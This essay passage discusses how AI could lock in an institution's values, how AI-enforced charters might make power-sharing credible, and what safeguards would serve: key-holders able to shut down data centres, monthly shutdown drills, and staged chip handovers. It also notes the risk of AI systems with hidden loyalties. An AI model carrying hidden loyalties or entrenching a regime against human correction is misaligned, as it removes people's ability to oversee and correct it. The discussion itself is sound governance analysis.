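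The institution would also need officials who kept to those goals. AI officials would not age or retire, and the institution could compare them with the stored original to find any that had changed. Finally, it would have to survive the threats that ended past regimes, including foreign armies, rebellions, the deaths of leaders and new technology that favoured different values. An institution with no strong rivals and loyal AI systems in every important job might avoid all of these.

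Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it would be good. Its feasibility also depends on developers learning to give AI systems precise and lasting goals, which nobody can reliably do now. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the blog's case for the importance of this century, and describes the blog's earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". But an institution would not have to last a million years to matter, since a tyranny that lasted 500 years would be bad enough.

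The same technology could make a fair agreement last. If rivals built AI systems to enforce a power-sharing charter against any signatory, a side that later became stronger could not simply break it. This might solve Fearon's commitment problem, otherwise one of the best reasons to doubt that a winner would share. The parties would first have to be confident that the systems had no hidden loyalties. They would also have to trust their own judgement in writing the charter, because its mistakes could last as long as its protections.

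The US Constitution set two limits on later amendments, only one of which expired. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would have banned the import of slaves, a rule that protected a great wrong but ended after 20 years. It also barred any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. This rule has no end date, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California.

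### Making the promise credible in advance

The most useful protections would take effect before anyone was clearly winning, while both rivals still had a reason to agree to them. A winner could break a promise to hand over keys to the data centres, which is why the designs for a joint project would distribute the keys at the start.

Where a handover has to happen gradually, smaller steps could avoid the deadlock of 1946. The United States could, for example, put a tenth of its AI chips under joint control each time China opened a tenth of its data centres to inspection. If either side stopped, the other would lose only what it gave up in the last step. This would work for chips, which the parties can divide and count, but not for a model or a research secret, which they cannot hand over in parts.

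Temporary powers could end automatically unless someone outside the government agreed to renew them. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and the first needs a simple majority while later ones need 60%. In a chamber of 100 with 55 government members, the government could pass the first extension alone but would need five opposition votes for any further one. Bostrom's key-holders would apply the same idea to AI, because the data centres would shut down if they stayed silent. Trump's 2019 emergency continued because his opponents needed a large majority to stop it, whereas South Africa's rule would eventually have required him to win 60% of the vote to continue it.

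The people who hold a check could also practise using it. Key-holders could shut down a data centre for an hour each month to test whether the keys worked and the operators obeyed. A company could publish the agreement that governs its trustees and give the trustees their own lawyers and technical staff, so they would not depend on management during a dispute. OpenAI's directors discovered how little support they had only after dismissing Altman.

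A charter could make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on any member disabling the others' vetoes, and set an expiry date on everything else so that future generations could correct most of its mistakes. All of these measures would require a leader to give something up, but it would give up much less if it agreed while its lead was still small and uncertain. If it refused even then, its rivals would have good reason to doubt that it would share control after winning.
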